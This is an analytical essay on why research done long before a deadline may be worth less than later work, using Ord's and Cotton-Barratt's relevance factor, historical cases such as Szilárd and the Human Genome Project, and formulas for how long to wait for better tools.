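# How early research falls short of later work on the same problem, and what that means for choosing problems

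## What it means for early research to fall short

Research on a problem that lies decades away is often worth less than the same amount of research done shortly before people need the answer. In July 2014, the philosopher Toby Ord illustrated this in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* with an imaginary researcher. She believes that artificial intelligence is the largest existential risk (a threat that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects), and she spends ten years on ways to make self-improving AI safer. Afterwards she may learn that a different risk, or a different part of AI, mattered more. She may find that mainstream AI researchers would have done her work anyway, or that she would have achieved more by working on policy to regulate AI research. In any of these cases, she has wasted part of the decade. If she had done the work later, she would have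 had a better idea of what to work on.

Ord calls the underlying condition nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the less people can tell about what form it will take, how likely it is and how best to deal with it. In his March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord points out that nine years earlier there were no large language models and no transformers, the type of neural network those models use. Anyone working on AI safety at the start of 2017 was therefore doing so before anyone had published the basic design of these models.

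The loss from doing research early can be measured with a relevance factor, n. This is the estimated contribution of one unit of research, such as a researcher-year, to solving the problem if done now, divided by its expected contribution if done shortly before the deadline. The deadline is the date by which people need a solution. If n is 1, timing makes no difference, and if n is 0.1, ten researcher-years now contribute as much as one near the deadline. The shortfall is the amount by which n is below 1, so in the second case it is 0.9. The comparison assumes the same hours from equally able people, but the later researcher has better tools and knows more about the problem, and the ratio measures the effect of that advantage.

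n describes one extra unit of work, with everyone else's work held fixed. It does not follow from n = 0.1 that a whole field should sit idle until the last year, and Ord says plainly that it shouldn't.

### Where the idea and the one-tenth figure come from

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt (2015) turned Ord's qualitative point into a term, n, in a formula for comparing risks that might arrive early with risks that might arrive late. He describes n as the relevance of an extra unit of work now, and asks "how suboptimal" that work is compared with work done when AI has nearly arrived. He sets no scale for n, but the natural reading of his comparison gives near-deadline work the value 1, which lets us compare n across problems.

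Both texts came out of the Global Priorities Project, an Oxford-based effort to work out which problems deserve resources first, and Cotton-Barratt thanks Ord for conversations and comments on drafts. Their agreement that early work loses value is therefore not independent. They drew different conclusions from it. Ord wanted the following decade spent more on building up people, money and a sense of direction, with specific research mostly left until later. Cotton-Barratt mainly argues that, other things being equal, earlier work and earlier risks deserve preference, partly because nobody knows when the risks will come. He accepts nearsightedness but thinks other considerations may outweigh it.

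Ord also thought it "quite plausible" that research on a particular risk, done straight away, "could have less than a tenth the expected value" of the same research done later. The work might turn out to address the wrong risk, or the right risk in the wrong way. Other people might have done it anyway, or later tools might have made it easier. Ord gives no data or calculation for this judgement, and he says that he has only described the effects qualitatively and that quantitative models might bring large gains. Saying that research "could have" this little value is also much weaker than claiming that n is 0.1.

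The guess applies to a risk that Ord placed 25 to 35 years away. He took that range from a survey of 174 experts, whose median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the leading researchers in the field. In a July 2026 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin (2026), Ord gave 2038 as his own median for transformative AI, a somewhat more demanding milestone. The expected date has hardly changed, but it is now only about twelve years away. Since n must rise to 1 by the deadline, a value that was right in 2014 is probably too low today, though nobody has measured how fast n climbs.

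The figure applies to direct research, which Ord calls object-level work. This is work on the problem itself, such as looking for a way to give an AI system the right values. Capacity-building work improves or enlarges later efforts, for example by training students, raising money, or finding out which direction a field should take. Money raised today can go to whatever looks most urgent in 2040, so it suffers much less from nearsightedness. Ord thought it just as plausible that some capacity-building work now could produce ten times as much value. Direct research can also build capacity, since a study may contribute nothing to the solution and still draw a dozen graduate students into the field. In Cotton-Barratt's simplest model, extra work doesn't affect how much other people do, so n covers only the study's contribution to the solution, and the students count separately.

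### Discounting, crowding, luck and probability

People confuse the shortfall with several other reasons for caring less about distant problems. This is harmful because some of those reasons support the opposite conclusion.

Pure time preference, the economists' term for caring less about a benefit simply because it arrives later, doesn't affect n. If the deadline is 2046, a researcher-year in 2026 and one in 2045 both produce their benefit in 2046, by raising the chance of having a solution then. Any discount on benefits in 2046 applies equally to both, so it cancels when we divide one by the other. Someone who didn't discount later benefits at all would still value the early year less if n were below 1.

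A discount rate can also represent the risk that an unrelated catastrophe makes the research useless before anyone needs it. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models how fast funders should spend money on making artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human-level ability across the board) go well. The model has one parameter for that risk and another for how quickly research loses relevance as scientific paradigms change. The second is much closer to Ord's worry. In the paper's results, a higher discount rate means spending more now, whereas research that goes stale quickly is, other things being equal, a reason to hold back. Combining the two into a single discount rate can therefore give the wrong advice about when to spend.

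Diminishing returns are a separate effect. Each extra unit of work on a problem adds less than the one before, so a researcher-year achieves less on a problem that thousands of people will eventually work on. The effect depends on the total work done by the deadline, and starting early does not avoid it, because a researcher who takes the easy questions leaves the harder ones to her successors. A reader who replied to Ord in July 2014 supposed that AI risks might arrive in 10 years or in 50, with a great deal of safety research happening after year 20. Research done immediately would then be a larger share of the total if the early date turned out to be right. The reader was correct, but this argument is about crowding and would hold even if n were 1 for both dates. Ord separates the two effects in the 2026 interview, where he grants that work aimed at an early arrival of AI is both more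 concrete and more neglected. Being more concrete raises n, while being neglected makes the work more valuable through diminishing returns, without changing n.

The shortfall is partly due to luck. Suppose ten approaches to a problem look equally promising today, but only one will work. A researcher now has to choose without knowing which, while a researcher near the deadline can see which one it is. If nothing else differs between them, the relevance factor n is 0.1. This is an average over outcomes, taken before anyone knows which will occur, since the early research has a nine in ten chance of being worth nothing and a one in ten chance of being worth as much as late work. A single result, whether an early programme that came to nothing or a celebrated early success, therefore doesn't show whether n was low or high. Estimating n from history would require the whole set of early research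 efforts, including the forgotten ones, which is hard to assemble.

The same distinction applies to blame. Ord faults his imaginary researcher for putting herself "unnecessarily at the mercy of bad luck", not for failing to foresee the future. The risk was unnecessary if she could have waited, or spent the decade on something less exposed to luck. But if the deadline might have fallen within that decade, she had to take the risk to have any chance at all, and research that later looks wasted may still have been her best choice.

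Last, the problem may never arise. That possibility lowers the value of working on it today, but it is not part of n, which compares early and late contributions assuming that people do end up facing the problem. Cotton-Barratt uses a separate factor, p, for the probability that the problem arises. Ord's essay does not separate the two. He thinks likelihood is among the things we see poorly from a distance, and the chance of having worked on the wrong risk comes first among his reasons for guessing one-tenth. Using Ord's tenth as n in Cotton-Barratt's formula and then multiplying by p would therefore count some of the same doubt twice.

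### Deadlines, near problems and distant ones

Nobody knows the deadline for most problems. The examples so far are exceptions. An astronomer who has computed a comet's orbit, for instance, knows the deadline for deflecting it. For AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, Ord puts the deadline at the arrival of transformative AI. He defines this as systems that are capable of taking over the world and that at least double the pace of scientific progress. His median estimate is 2038, but his 80 per cent interval runs from 3 years to 100.

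With a spread that wide, n can take very different values. A paper on the safety of present-day language models might have an n close to 1 if the deadline falls in 2029 and a very small one if it falls in 2080, and its value today is some weighted mixture of the two. The definition also compares work now with work done shortly before the deadline, but nobody can plan to do research shortly before an unknown date. Ord thinks the uncertainty about AI is very unlikely to lift until events are upon us, when there will be time only for the most hurried responses. Near-deadline work is still a standard for measuring early work, but whether anyone could choose to wait and do it depends on how much warning they get.

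A near problem has a deadline that is soon, and a distant problem has one that is far off. The line between them is drawn for convenience. Cotton-Barratt put it at twenty years, a cut-off he called somewhat arbitrary. He treated making AI safe if it arrived within two decades of 2015 as one problem, and making it safe if it arrived in the five decades after that as another. His division shows that a single risk can contain both a near and a distant problem, and that the two may call for different work. The EA Forum's *Timing of existential risk mitigation*, a topic page on a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with their time and money, gives a similar case from climate change. If the climate does great damage within the next decade, the cause will probably be some feedback that nobody foresaw rather than the slow accumulation of warming from industrial emissions, so somebody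 preparing for the coming decade would study different things from somebody preparing for the next century.

A person committed to one problem has to decide when to work on it, and for that the problem's own n matters. If n is 0.1, she has a strong reason to do something else first, provided she has something else useful to do and the deadline isn't close. A person choosing between two problems to work on this year needs only the ratio of their relevance factors to account for the shortfall. If n is 0.1 for both, the shortfall is severe but doesn't affect the comparison. If n is 0.8 for the near problem and 0.2 for the distant one, the distant problem needs a more than fourfold advantage from other factors to be the better use of the year. For example, it might be more likely to arise, or fewer people might ever work on it.

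## Why early research falls short

A relevance factor of 0.2 or 0.1 can come from several moderate losses rather than one large mistake. Ord named four in his essay for the Global Priorities Project: working on the wrong part of the problem, taking the wrong approach, doing what others would have done anyway, and working before better tools exist. An approach fails most obviously when the paradigm (the basic way people build a technology or do a science) changes and makes it irrelevant.

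### How the losses multiply

Suppose there is a 0.6 chance that a researcher today has picked a part of the problem that turns out to matter, a 0.5 chance that her approach still applies when people need it, and a 0.6 chance that nobody else would have reached her result by the deadline. Suppose also that a later researcher with better tools would need half the time, so an hour now is worth half an hour then. The product is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.09, close to Ord's one-tenth. The figures are invented, but none is extreme.

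Each figure is a ratio comparing the early researcher with a late one, who also makes mistakes. If someone working just before the deadline has a 0.9 chance of picking the right part, the early researcher needs only a 0.54 chance for the ratio to be 0.6.

How finely we divide the causes affects n as much as the values we give them, because a product of fractions shrinks as the list grows. Four factors have to average about 0.56 to give one-tenth, and if each were 0.8, n would be 0.41. If somebody split "the wrong part of the problem" into two causes and gave each 0.6, they would get 0.054 instead of 0.09 without having learned anything.

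Multiplying the four figures assumes that the losses are independent, which is unlikely because a change of paradigm is often the reason part of the problem stops mattering. If these two losses overlapped as much as the numbers allow, the chance of avoiding both would be 0.5 rather than 0.3, and n would be 0.15.

Other links lower n. Other people most want to do the work that matters and still applies. In structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules, *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) found that the projects with the most scientific potential also drew the most competition. If the chance that nobody else would have reached the result is 0.4 instead of 0.6 for useful work, n falls to 0.06.

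Redundancy and tools also overlap, since better tools are one reason others would have reached a result. The work left after we exclude those results is probably harder, and new tools may save less time on it. The table shows how each adjustment changes n.

| Assumption | Right part, and approach still applies | Nobody else would have done it | Value of an hour now, relative to later | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
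| The losses are independent | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Paradigm change explains most wrong choices of part | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Useful work attracts other people | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| Tools save less time on work nobody else would do | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.14 |
| All three adjustments | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.16 |

An exact calculation would make each factor conditional on the ones before it, starting with the chance of picking the right part, then the chance that the approach still applies if that part was right, and so on. Nobody has data for these conditional chances. With these invented figures, the answer is well below 1 in every row, but the largest is more than twice the smallest.

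The product n excludes p, the probability that the problem arises, because Cotton-Barratt's formula already accounts for it. If p were 0.5 and were included as a fifth cause, n would drop from 0.09 to 0.045, and the formula would then halve the value of the work a second time.

Which factors go into p and which go into n depends on how we define the problem. Suppose there is a 0.8 chance that AI becomes dangerous and, if it does, a 0.6 chance that the danger comes from systems that learn by trial and error. If a researcher who studies such systems defines her problem as "dangerous AI", p is 0.8 and the 0.6 is one of the factors in n. If she defines it as "dangerous trial-and-error learners", p is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and n no longer includes the 0.6. Either definition works as long as she counts the 0.6 only once.

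### Szilárd and the wrong elements

The physicist Leó Szilárd patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, eleven years before the first nuclear weapon. People cite him as someone who foresaw a dangerous technology and acted in time to reduce the risk, so his case may count against the claim that early work falls short. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, published a study in which Katja Grace checked the story. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her conclusions and notes that nobody had separately vetted them. According to the summary, Szilárd correctly predicted that a chain reaction was possible, that it could produce bombs thousands of times more powerful than existing ones, and that such bombs could play a critical part in the conflict with Germany. But the patent didn't keep the technology secret or interest the military, and it is unclear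 which of these he wanted.

In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian told Grace why Szilárd's patent achieved so little. In 1934 nobody knew about fission, the splitting of a heavy nucleus, which scientists discovered only in late 1938. Szilárd claimed only that a chain reaction could follow if one neutron could set off a reaction that released more than one. He did not know what that reaction would be, and he imagined something closer to artificial radioactivity than to fission. He wanted to start his experiments with iridium, element 77, but the element that mattered was uranium, element 92.

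Szilárd planned to fire neutrons at many materials, so with enough money he might eventually have got to uranium. Even that might not have been enough, because Enrico Fermi had already bombarded uranium by 1935 and found radioactive products, and neither he nor Szilárd realised that they came from fission. Szilárd was right about the weapon but planned the wrong experiments, which is the first of the losses in the product. Wellerstein also thinks that other physicists had good reason to ignore Szilárd, because no experiment supported his speculations.

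The early work did prepare Szilárd for the discovery of fission. When he heard about it, he had been thinking about chain reactions for five years, and by his own recollection he saw at once that this might be the reaction he needed. He set up a small experiment and found that fission releases extra neutrons. He also persuaded American, British and Danish scientists not to publish on chain reactions. Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris refused, and his paper led several governments to start weapons programmes. Grace concluded that Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, although that project fell far behind the American one for unrelated reasons.

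Wellerstein considers the secrecy campaign Szilárd's most important contribution. It began in 1939, only six years before the bomb, after the discovery of fission had clarified the problem for physicists. The case is evidence that work done a decade early can have some value. But it is poor evidence for early direct research, since the patent did almost nothing and the benefit came from Szilárd already being prepared when fission was discovered.

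Success in 1934 might even have done harm. According to Physics World's *Leo Szilard*, Szilard was later glad that he had not started his search for the chain reaction in Britain, because the work might have given Germany the bomb first. A product of four positive fractions is always positive, so it cannot represent such harm.

### Horses, cars and the paradigmatic gap

In 2018 a computer scientist who had just attended a workshop on AI safety described a "paradigmatic gap" between current safety research and the systems it was meant to help with. The research dealt with moderately more powerful systems, including methods for specifying and supervising the rewards from which a system learns, and researchers often justified it by its relevance to far more powerful AI later. He argued that both the questions and the answers might depend on the current way of building AI, and might no longer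 matter if that changed.

One example is horse-drawn transport. New York in the 1890s had over a hundred thousand horses for moving people and freight. They filled the streets with manure, which bred flies that spread typhoid. Carcasses also filled the streets, because the average city horse survived less than three years of work. Restricting horses would have stalled the city's growth, so a planner would naturally have looked for better ways to remove the waste. Electric trolleys and cars then solved the problem by replacing the horses.

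This example mixes n with p. If the problem is horse manure, it never became the crisis people feared, which should be counted in p. The same author's remark about collisions is a better example. Runaway horses injured pedestrians and riders, and cars injure people too, but what worked for horses looks nothing like an airbag or a stop light. An engineer who worked on horse collisions in 1895 to make the streets of 1950 safer would have had a very low n. If she wanted to make the streets of 1896 safer, the later arrival of the car would not have made her work less useful.

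The horse example doesn't show how often such changes occur. Its author listed features of machine learning that might disappear, among them the separation of training from use, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), and training by many small adjustments to a model's parameters. He expected most of the features he listed to be obsolete within decades, but he called this an intuition and said the probability was hard to quantify. Eight years later, AI developers still rely on all three. Eight years is too short to refute him, but the continued use of these features is some evidence against assuming that a paradigm will soon disappear.

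Kumar (2016) gives a similar warning in *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt*, a profile from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. Researchers could spend years making deep neural networks safe and transparent, only for general AI to arrive on an entirely different architecture. So far the leading systems are still deep neural networks, but their design had not been published in 2016. Whether that counts as a change of paradigm for a piece of research depends on how much the research assumed. A method for studying neural networks in general could survive the new design, while one that relied on the details of a particular 2016 system probably would not. The writer who gave the horse example accepted that the most philosophical safety research would survive a change of paradigm, but doubted that the more technical work would.

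### Results that others would have reached anyway

A result is redundant if people would have had it by the deadline without the early work. Nobody can tell from the historical record whether a result was redundant. Suppose a researcher proves a theorem in 2026, the deadline is 2040, and somebody else would otherwise have proved it in 2035. The early proof is redundant because people would have had the theorem by 2040 anyway, but the record will contain only one proof and one discoverer.

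Her proof still gives people the theorem nine years sooner, which matters if they build on it. It also frees the person who would have proved it in 2035. If that person works on the same problem, they can spend the time on another part of it, so the early proof is worth at least the time they save. If better tools have halved the work by 2035, a year spent on the proof in 2026 saves that person half a year. The redundancy and the better tools are then a single loss, and multiplying by a factor for each would count it twice.

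The saving disappears if the other person works for a company that would have proved the theorem for commercial reasons, because the company will spend the freed time on its products instead of the problem. Ord's example is of this type, since he imagines mainstream AI researchers doing the safety researcher's work as part of their normal work. The 0.6 factor should therefore cover only results that would have come without taking time from people working on the problem.

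Szilárd's most famous act may have been redundant. In August 1939 he got Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt about the possibility of a German atomic bomb, and Physics World credits the letter with eventually leading to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. Wellerstein disagrees. He told Grace that Roosevelt's adviser Alexander Sachs already knew about fission, and that the letter produced only a modest committee to fund experiments. By about 1941, the Americans had concluded that bombs were probably too difficult to be worth the effort.

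The change came from Britain, where scientists had concluded in 1941 that the United States could build a bomb without great difficulty. The chair of the American committee did not pass on their report. A British emissary then persuaded the science administrator Vannevar Bush, who took control of the research and moved it into production by late 1942. Wellerstein suspects that without the letter, another part of the government would have set up a similar committee by 1940. He admits that this is speculative, and that the committee may have kept some scientists from taking other war work. Grace also concluded that the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration.

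The letter came only six years before the bomb, so redundancy is not limited to very early work. A long wait lowers n by adding redundancy, since many more people have a chance to reach the same result in thirty years than in three.

### The genome and the price of tools

The Human Genome Project, the international effort to read all of human DNA, started before the tools were cheap. When biologists proposed it in the mid-1980s, reading one letter of DNA cost a few dollars, and the genome has about three billion letters. Critics objected to spending so much on slow, routine work. In 1988 a committee of the US National Research Council recommended going ahead, but concentrating at first on mapping the chromosomes and improving the technology, and leaving most of the sequencing until it cost less. The project began in 1990 with a planned budget of about $3 billion over fifteen years, and its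 leaders declared it complete in 2003. A laboratory can now sequence a person's genome for less than $1,000.

A dollar spent in 1990 was worth far more than the one three-millionth of a current dollar that dividing one figure by the other suggests. The $3 billion also paid for maps, the genomes of other organisms and better methods. Laboratories today usually read DNA in short fragments and work out where they belong by comparing them with the reference genome that the project produced, so the first genome is part of the reason later ones are cheap. The project also had no deadline of the kind n requires, because biologists could use the sequence as soon as they had it, and waiting would have delayed that use by years.

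Even so, the price fell enormously, which shows that the tools factor can be far smaller than the 0.5 in the example. The committee's answer was to improve the tools first. Whether it is worth waiting for better tools depends on how fast they improve.

### Hurried research and early research

Hill and Stein carefully measured the quality of structural biology research that people finished too soon. Their data come from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where scientists around the world submit the structures they have worked out. The archive scores structures on objective measures of quality, and Hill and Stein combined three of them: how fine the detail in the X-ray data is, how well the proposed structure fits data that the scientist set aside as a check, and how many implausible bond angles the structure has.

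From 128,876 structures deposited up to 2018, they selected 20,434, keeping only the first structure of each protein. They estimated each protein's potential by predicting how often other scientists would cite the result, based on facts scientists could know in advance, such as the organism the protein came from and the number of existing papers about it.

Structures of proteins at the 90th percentile of potential were about 60 per cent more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th. A structure was in a race if a second team had already submitted the same one when the first team's came out. Scientists finished the high-potential structures about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of those structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower. Adjusting for the proteins' size reduced the quality gap by only a tenth, so the gap wasn't mainly due to important proteins being harder. The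 gap also appeared among projects led by the same scientist, though it was somewhat smaller.

Hill and Stein also looked at publicly funded groups that aim to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups publish only about a fifth of their structures in journals, so they have less reason to race. On average they worked faster than other scientists and produced better structures, but their proteins were simpler. Hill and Stein therefore compared how steeply quality fell as potential rose, and found that it fell less steeply in these groups. They also surveyed 8,237 researchers in several sciences and randomly varied how much competition an imagined project faced. In nearly every field, those who expected more competition planned fewer checks.

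Later teams recovered about three-quarters of the lost quality, but this was expensive because improving a structure usually takes a new crystal and a new experiment. A typical structure costs about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that the repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971, depending on the assumed cost per structure and the method of counting repeats.

None of this shows that early work is worse. The main analyses control for the year scientists submitted a structure, so they compare hurried and careful work from the same period, done with the same generation of equipment. That removes most of the difference that n is supposed to measure. A deadline thirty years away gives a researcher little reason to hurry. Researchers are more likely to hurry in the last months before a deadline. If that damages their work as it damaged the protein structures, late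 research is worth less than we would otherwise think, and n is higher.

A poor first attempt keeps more of its value when later researchers can extend it than when they have to redo it. Hill and Stein contrast the protein structures with a survey of egg proteins from more than 700 bird species that the ornithologist Charles Sibley published in 1960. If Sibley had stopped halfway, someone else could have added the missing species without repeating his work. But a structural biologist who wants a sharper picture of a protein has to start almost from scratch.

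### What the historical record leaves out

One might try to estimate n by collecting cases like these and counting how many early efforts succeeded. AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, tried to collect such cases in *Examples of early action on risks* (2016). It looked for past efforts that resembled work on AI risk. The threat had to be new and complicated, with leading scientists mostly unconcerned and little feedback along the way. The response had to be useful mainly against that threat, and to begin at least fifteen years before people expected the threat to occur.

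The resulting list has four entries: Szilárd's patent, his secrecy campaign, the Einstein letter, and *The World Set Free*, a 1914 novel in which H. G. Wells described nuclear weapons. AI Impacts was not sure that Wells wrote the novel to reduce the danger. It wanted to know whether successful efforts of this kind are rare because few people try or because most attempts fail, but four entries about a single technology are not enough to tell.

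The larger difficulty is that some early work has been forgotten. A physicist who spent 1934 working on a danger that never materialised, or whose work on a real danger led nowhere, is unlikely to have a biographer. Leaving such people out makes early research look better than it was. Overlooking the mistakes in one person's work has the same effect. Wellerstein thinks Szilárd's patent looks visionary only if we ignore the many parts that were wrong. Early research can also look worse than it was, because an idea that everyone later adopted may become so familiar that nobody remembers who had it or when. We don't know how far these two biases offset each other.

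Comparing a field's early results with its later ones has a different fault, which is that the later researchers did better partly because they had the earlier results. Scientists solving a protein structure today can often start from a similar structure that has already been solved, which makes the work cheaper. If the first generation had waited, the second would have had less to start from. Comparing the two generations directly attributes all the improvement to timing, and so makes n look too low.

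Luck limits what we can learn from any one case. In his study of the atomic bomb's development, Ord (2022) points out that the process was complex and partly random, and might go differently a second time. If Joliot-Curie had agreed to keep quiet, historians might now praise Szilárd's secrecy campaign for its foresight, although its expected value in early 1939 would have been the same.

No published study appears to measure n directly. A project of Cotton-Barratt's, for which the Future of Life Institute recommended $119,670, came closest. Kumar writes that part of the plan was to estimate nearsightedness from historical predictions of how people would deal with coming challenges. This design is sensible because predictions written down at the time include the bad ones. The September 2016 profile lists a workshop, some informal models and several research outlines from Cotton-Barratt's work,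 but no estimate of nearsightedness. The figures in Cotton-Barratt's 2015 report are guesses by five researchers at his institute, who rated work on near AI scenarios anywhere from half to three times as relevant as work on distant ones.

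## When waiting for better tools finishes the work sooner

If tools improve fast enough, a project that starts later can finish earlier. A wait calculation shows whether this applies to a particular project and, if so, when to start.

Suppose a project would take T months with today's tools, and the tools double the speed of the work every h months. A researcher who waits t months before starting then needs T/2^(t/h) months for the work itself, so her total time is

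t + T/2^(t/h).

Another month of waiting pays for itself only if it takes more than a month off the work. If the work would currently take L months, a month of waiting shortens it by about L × ln 2/h, where ln 2 (the natural logarithm of 2) is roughly 0.69. That is more than a month when L is greater than h/ln 2, or about 1.44 times the doubling time. So if T is below h/ln 2, she should start now. If T is above it, she should wait until the work has shrunk to exactly that length. Setting T/2^(t/h) equal to h/ln 2 and solving for t gives the best wait:

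t = (h/ln 2) × ln(T ln 2/h).

If tools halve the length of a project every 12 months, waiting finishes the work sooner only for projects that would take more than about 17 months with today's tools. The table gives the results, in months, for projects of several lengths.

| Length with today's tools | Best wait | Work after the wait | Finish | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
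| 24 | 5.7 | 17.3 | 23.0 | 1.0 |
| 36 | 12.7 | 17.3 | 30.0 | 6.0 |
| 48 | 17.7 | 17.3 | 35.0 | 13.0 |
| 120 | 33.5 | 17.3 | 50.8 | 69.2 |

The researcher should wait about 18 months before starting a 48-month project. She then finishes around month 35, after 17 months of work instead of 48. Waiting would finish a 24-month project only a month sooner, so she might as well start that one now.

Starting now can therefore be faster even when the relevance factor is low. At this rate of improvement, an hour of work today is worth only 1/32 of an hour five years from now. But a 12-month project finishes soonest if she starts now, because waiting a year would shorten the work by only six months.

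### Starships and slow computers

In A. E. van Vogt's 1944 story "Far Centaurus", a crew travels for 500 years to Alpha Centauri and finds it full of people who left later in faster ships. If every crew expects to be overtaken, nobody leaves. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, called this an incentive trap and showed that the incentive to wait eventually ends. His example was a trip to Barnard's Star, six light years away. According to the spaceflight blog Centauri Dreams, the trip would take 12,000 years at 150 kilometres per second, and Kennedy supposed that the achievable speed might double every 100 years. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes his best plan, which was to wait about 635 years and then travel for 145. Minimising the total of waiting and travel time gives almost the same answer, 638 and 144.

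A crew that leaves after the best departure date arrives later than one that leaves on it, so at some point it becomes irrational to keep waiting for a faster ship. The exact date hardly matters, though. Kennedy also described a wait of 690 years followed by a 100-year trip, for a total of 790 years. That crew would leave some fifty years after the best date but arrive only about eight years later than the earliest possible arrival.

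The rate of progress matters much more. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, estimated it by comparing an 1804 steam locomotive, which moved at about 1 metre per second, with the space probe Voyager 1, which was moving at 17 kilometres per second in 2015. Between the two, speed doubled every 15 years on average. At that rate, waiting gets travellers there sooner only if the trip would take more than 21.6 years today. For a trip that would take 100 years today, the best time to leave is about 33 years from now, with arrival about 55 years from now. Heller gives Kennedy's total for Barnard's Star as 712 years, although Kennedy's own figures add up to 780.

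Heller warns that the parameters of exponential growth are hard to determine, and does not claim that the trend will continue. Readers of Centauri Dreams' *The Incentive Trap* (2017) doubted that the trend was still continuing. One pointed out that Voyager's speed should be dated to the 1970s, when it was launched, and that craft leaving Earth have not become much faster since the 1960s. If we date Voyager's speed to its launch in 1977, the same two points give a doubling every 12 years until then, followed by forty years of little progress.

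In 1999, Gottbrath, Bailin and other astronomers at the University of Arizona had already published the same formula for computing, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*. They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. Under that assumption, a calculation that would take less than 26 months on a current machine finishes earliest if it starts immediately. For a calculation of 41.2 months, the best plan is to wait a year, buy a new computer and finish 26 months later, which saves a little over three months. The paper, which is partly a joke, also suggests spending two years at the beach, since a 40-month calculation finishes at about the same time whether it starts now or 25 months from now.

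### Changing tools halfway

Kennedy and Gottbrath both assume that people finish a project with the tools they started with. This is reasonable for a starship, and Kennedy (2013) explicitly assumes that voyagers' technology stays the same once they leave. It is also reasonable for someone who has spent the whole budget on one computer, but most researchers can change tools partway through a project.

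Suppose our researcher starts the 48-month project today and adopts every improvement as it appears, losing no time to switching. She finishes in 23 months, a year ahead of someone who waits 18 months and then sticks with the same tools. If she waits 18 months and adopts improvements after that, she finishes in month 30. So if upgrading takes no time, waiting never finishes the work sooner. It does save effort, since she works for 12 months if she starts late and for 23 if she starts now.

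People have also raised this objection to using the wait calculation for AI. Ethan Mollick, who builds teaching games at the Wharton business school, recommended the calculation for AI-assisted projects in *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation*, published in One Useful Thing. A reader replied that a team already working on a project can switch to a new model and keep its data, tests and understanding of the problem.

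However, upgrading usually takes extra work. A scientist who gets a better instrument may have to repeat her measurements, as the structural biologists did when they needed a new crystal for a sharper picture. The more work she would have to redo, the more her position resembles that of the starship's crew.

Some parts of a project also take the same time however good the tools are. A ship cannot reach Alpha Centauri, 4.3 light years away, in less than 4.3 years, and a medical trial that follows patients for two years takes two years. If better tools shorten only half of the 48-month project, the formula applies only to that half. The best wait then falls from 18 months to 6, and waiting saves her one month instead of 13.

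Finishing sooner is a fairly weak reason to delay research. Waiting gets the work done sooner only if the project is long, the tools are improving quickly, they can speed up nearly all of the work, and switching to them partway through is difficult. Saving effort is a better reason, and it applies to much shorter projects if nobody needs the result soon.

### Research that nobody needs yet

*Postponing research can sometimes be the optimal decision*, a post on the EA Forum, makes this argument with a simple inequality. Let a be the date when a new research tool arrives, d the time the project takes with the tool, and u the date when people will use the result. If

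a + d < u,

then waiting for the tool loses nothing, because the result will still be ready in time.

The post imagines a Project Uranus, which aims to find out how best to exploit the natural resources of Uranus. The project would take five years with current technology, and the answer is useless until spacecraft can get there. Suppose, with invented dates, that an AI system available in 2040 could do the project in six months, and that nobody will be able to mine Uranus before 2100. Somebody who starts today spends five years on work that would later take six months, and the result then sits unused for decades. The tool alone lowers the relevance factor, n, to 0.1.

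The case for delay is stronger when nobody needs the result until later than it is in a race to finish first. Each month of waiting in a race has to shorten the work by more than a month, but with a distant deadline any reduction in the work is a gain. If tools halve the length of the 12-month project every year and she wants the result as soon as possible, she should start now. But if nobody needs it for five years, she can start in four years and finish about three weeks later. If she started today, she would need about nine months, even if she adopted every improvement along the way.

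It also depends less on accurate forecasts. If the AI system arrives in 2060 instead of 2040, Project Uranus is still ready long before 2100. If it never arrives, somebody can start in 2095 with the old methods and finish on time. That fallback requires knowing u, which nobody knows for AI alignment.

The post concedes that real dates are vague and that a result may be useful to different degrees at different times. The second point is more serious, because it is easy to set u too late by thinking only of the final use. If knowing what is on Uranus would change how engineers design a spacecraft in 2060, the project has to be ready by 2060, when people first use the result. An early answer can also show that nobody should build the spacecraft.

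A reader of the post added that other people are more likely to take on a project once a tool makes it easier, so early work on it may also turn out to be redundant.

The value of the time a researcher saves by waiting depends on what she does with it. She might spend it on a problem with a nearer deadline, and a funder could invest the project's money in the meantime. The argument for waiting is most tempting for projects that are mostly programming, such as some AI safety projects, which a team might put off until AI can write the code.

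### What can go wrong during the wait

The tools may improve more slowly than the researcher expects. Suppose she delays a 48-month project by 18 months because she thinks the tools will double her speed every 12 months. If her speed actually doubles every 24 months, she finishes around month 46 or 47, still slightly earlier than if she hadn't waited. If it doubles every 36 months, she finishes about four months late. If the tools don't improve at all, she finishes 18 months late, which is more than the 13 months she hoped to gain. She can limit the loss by checking the tools while she waits. If they haven't improved after six months, she should reconsider and perhaps start.

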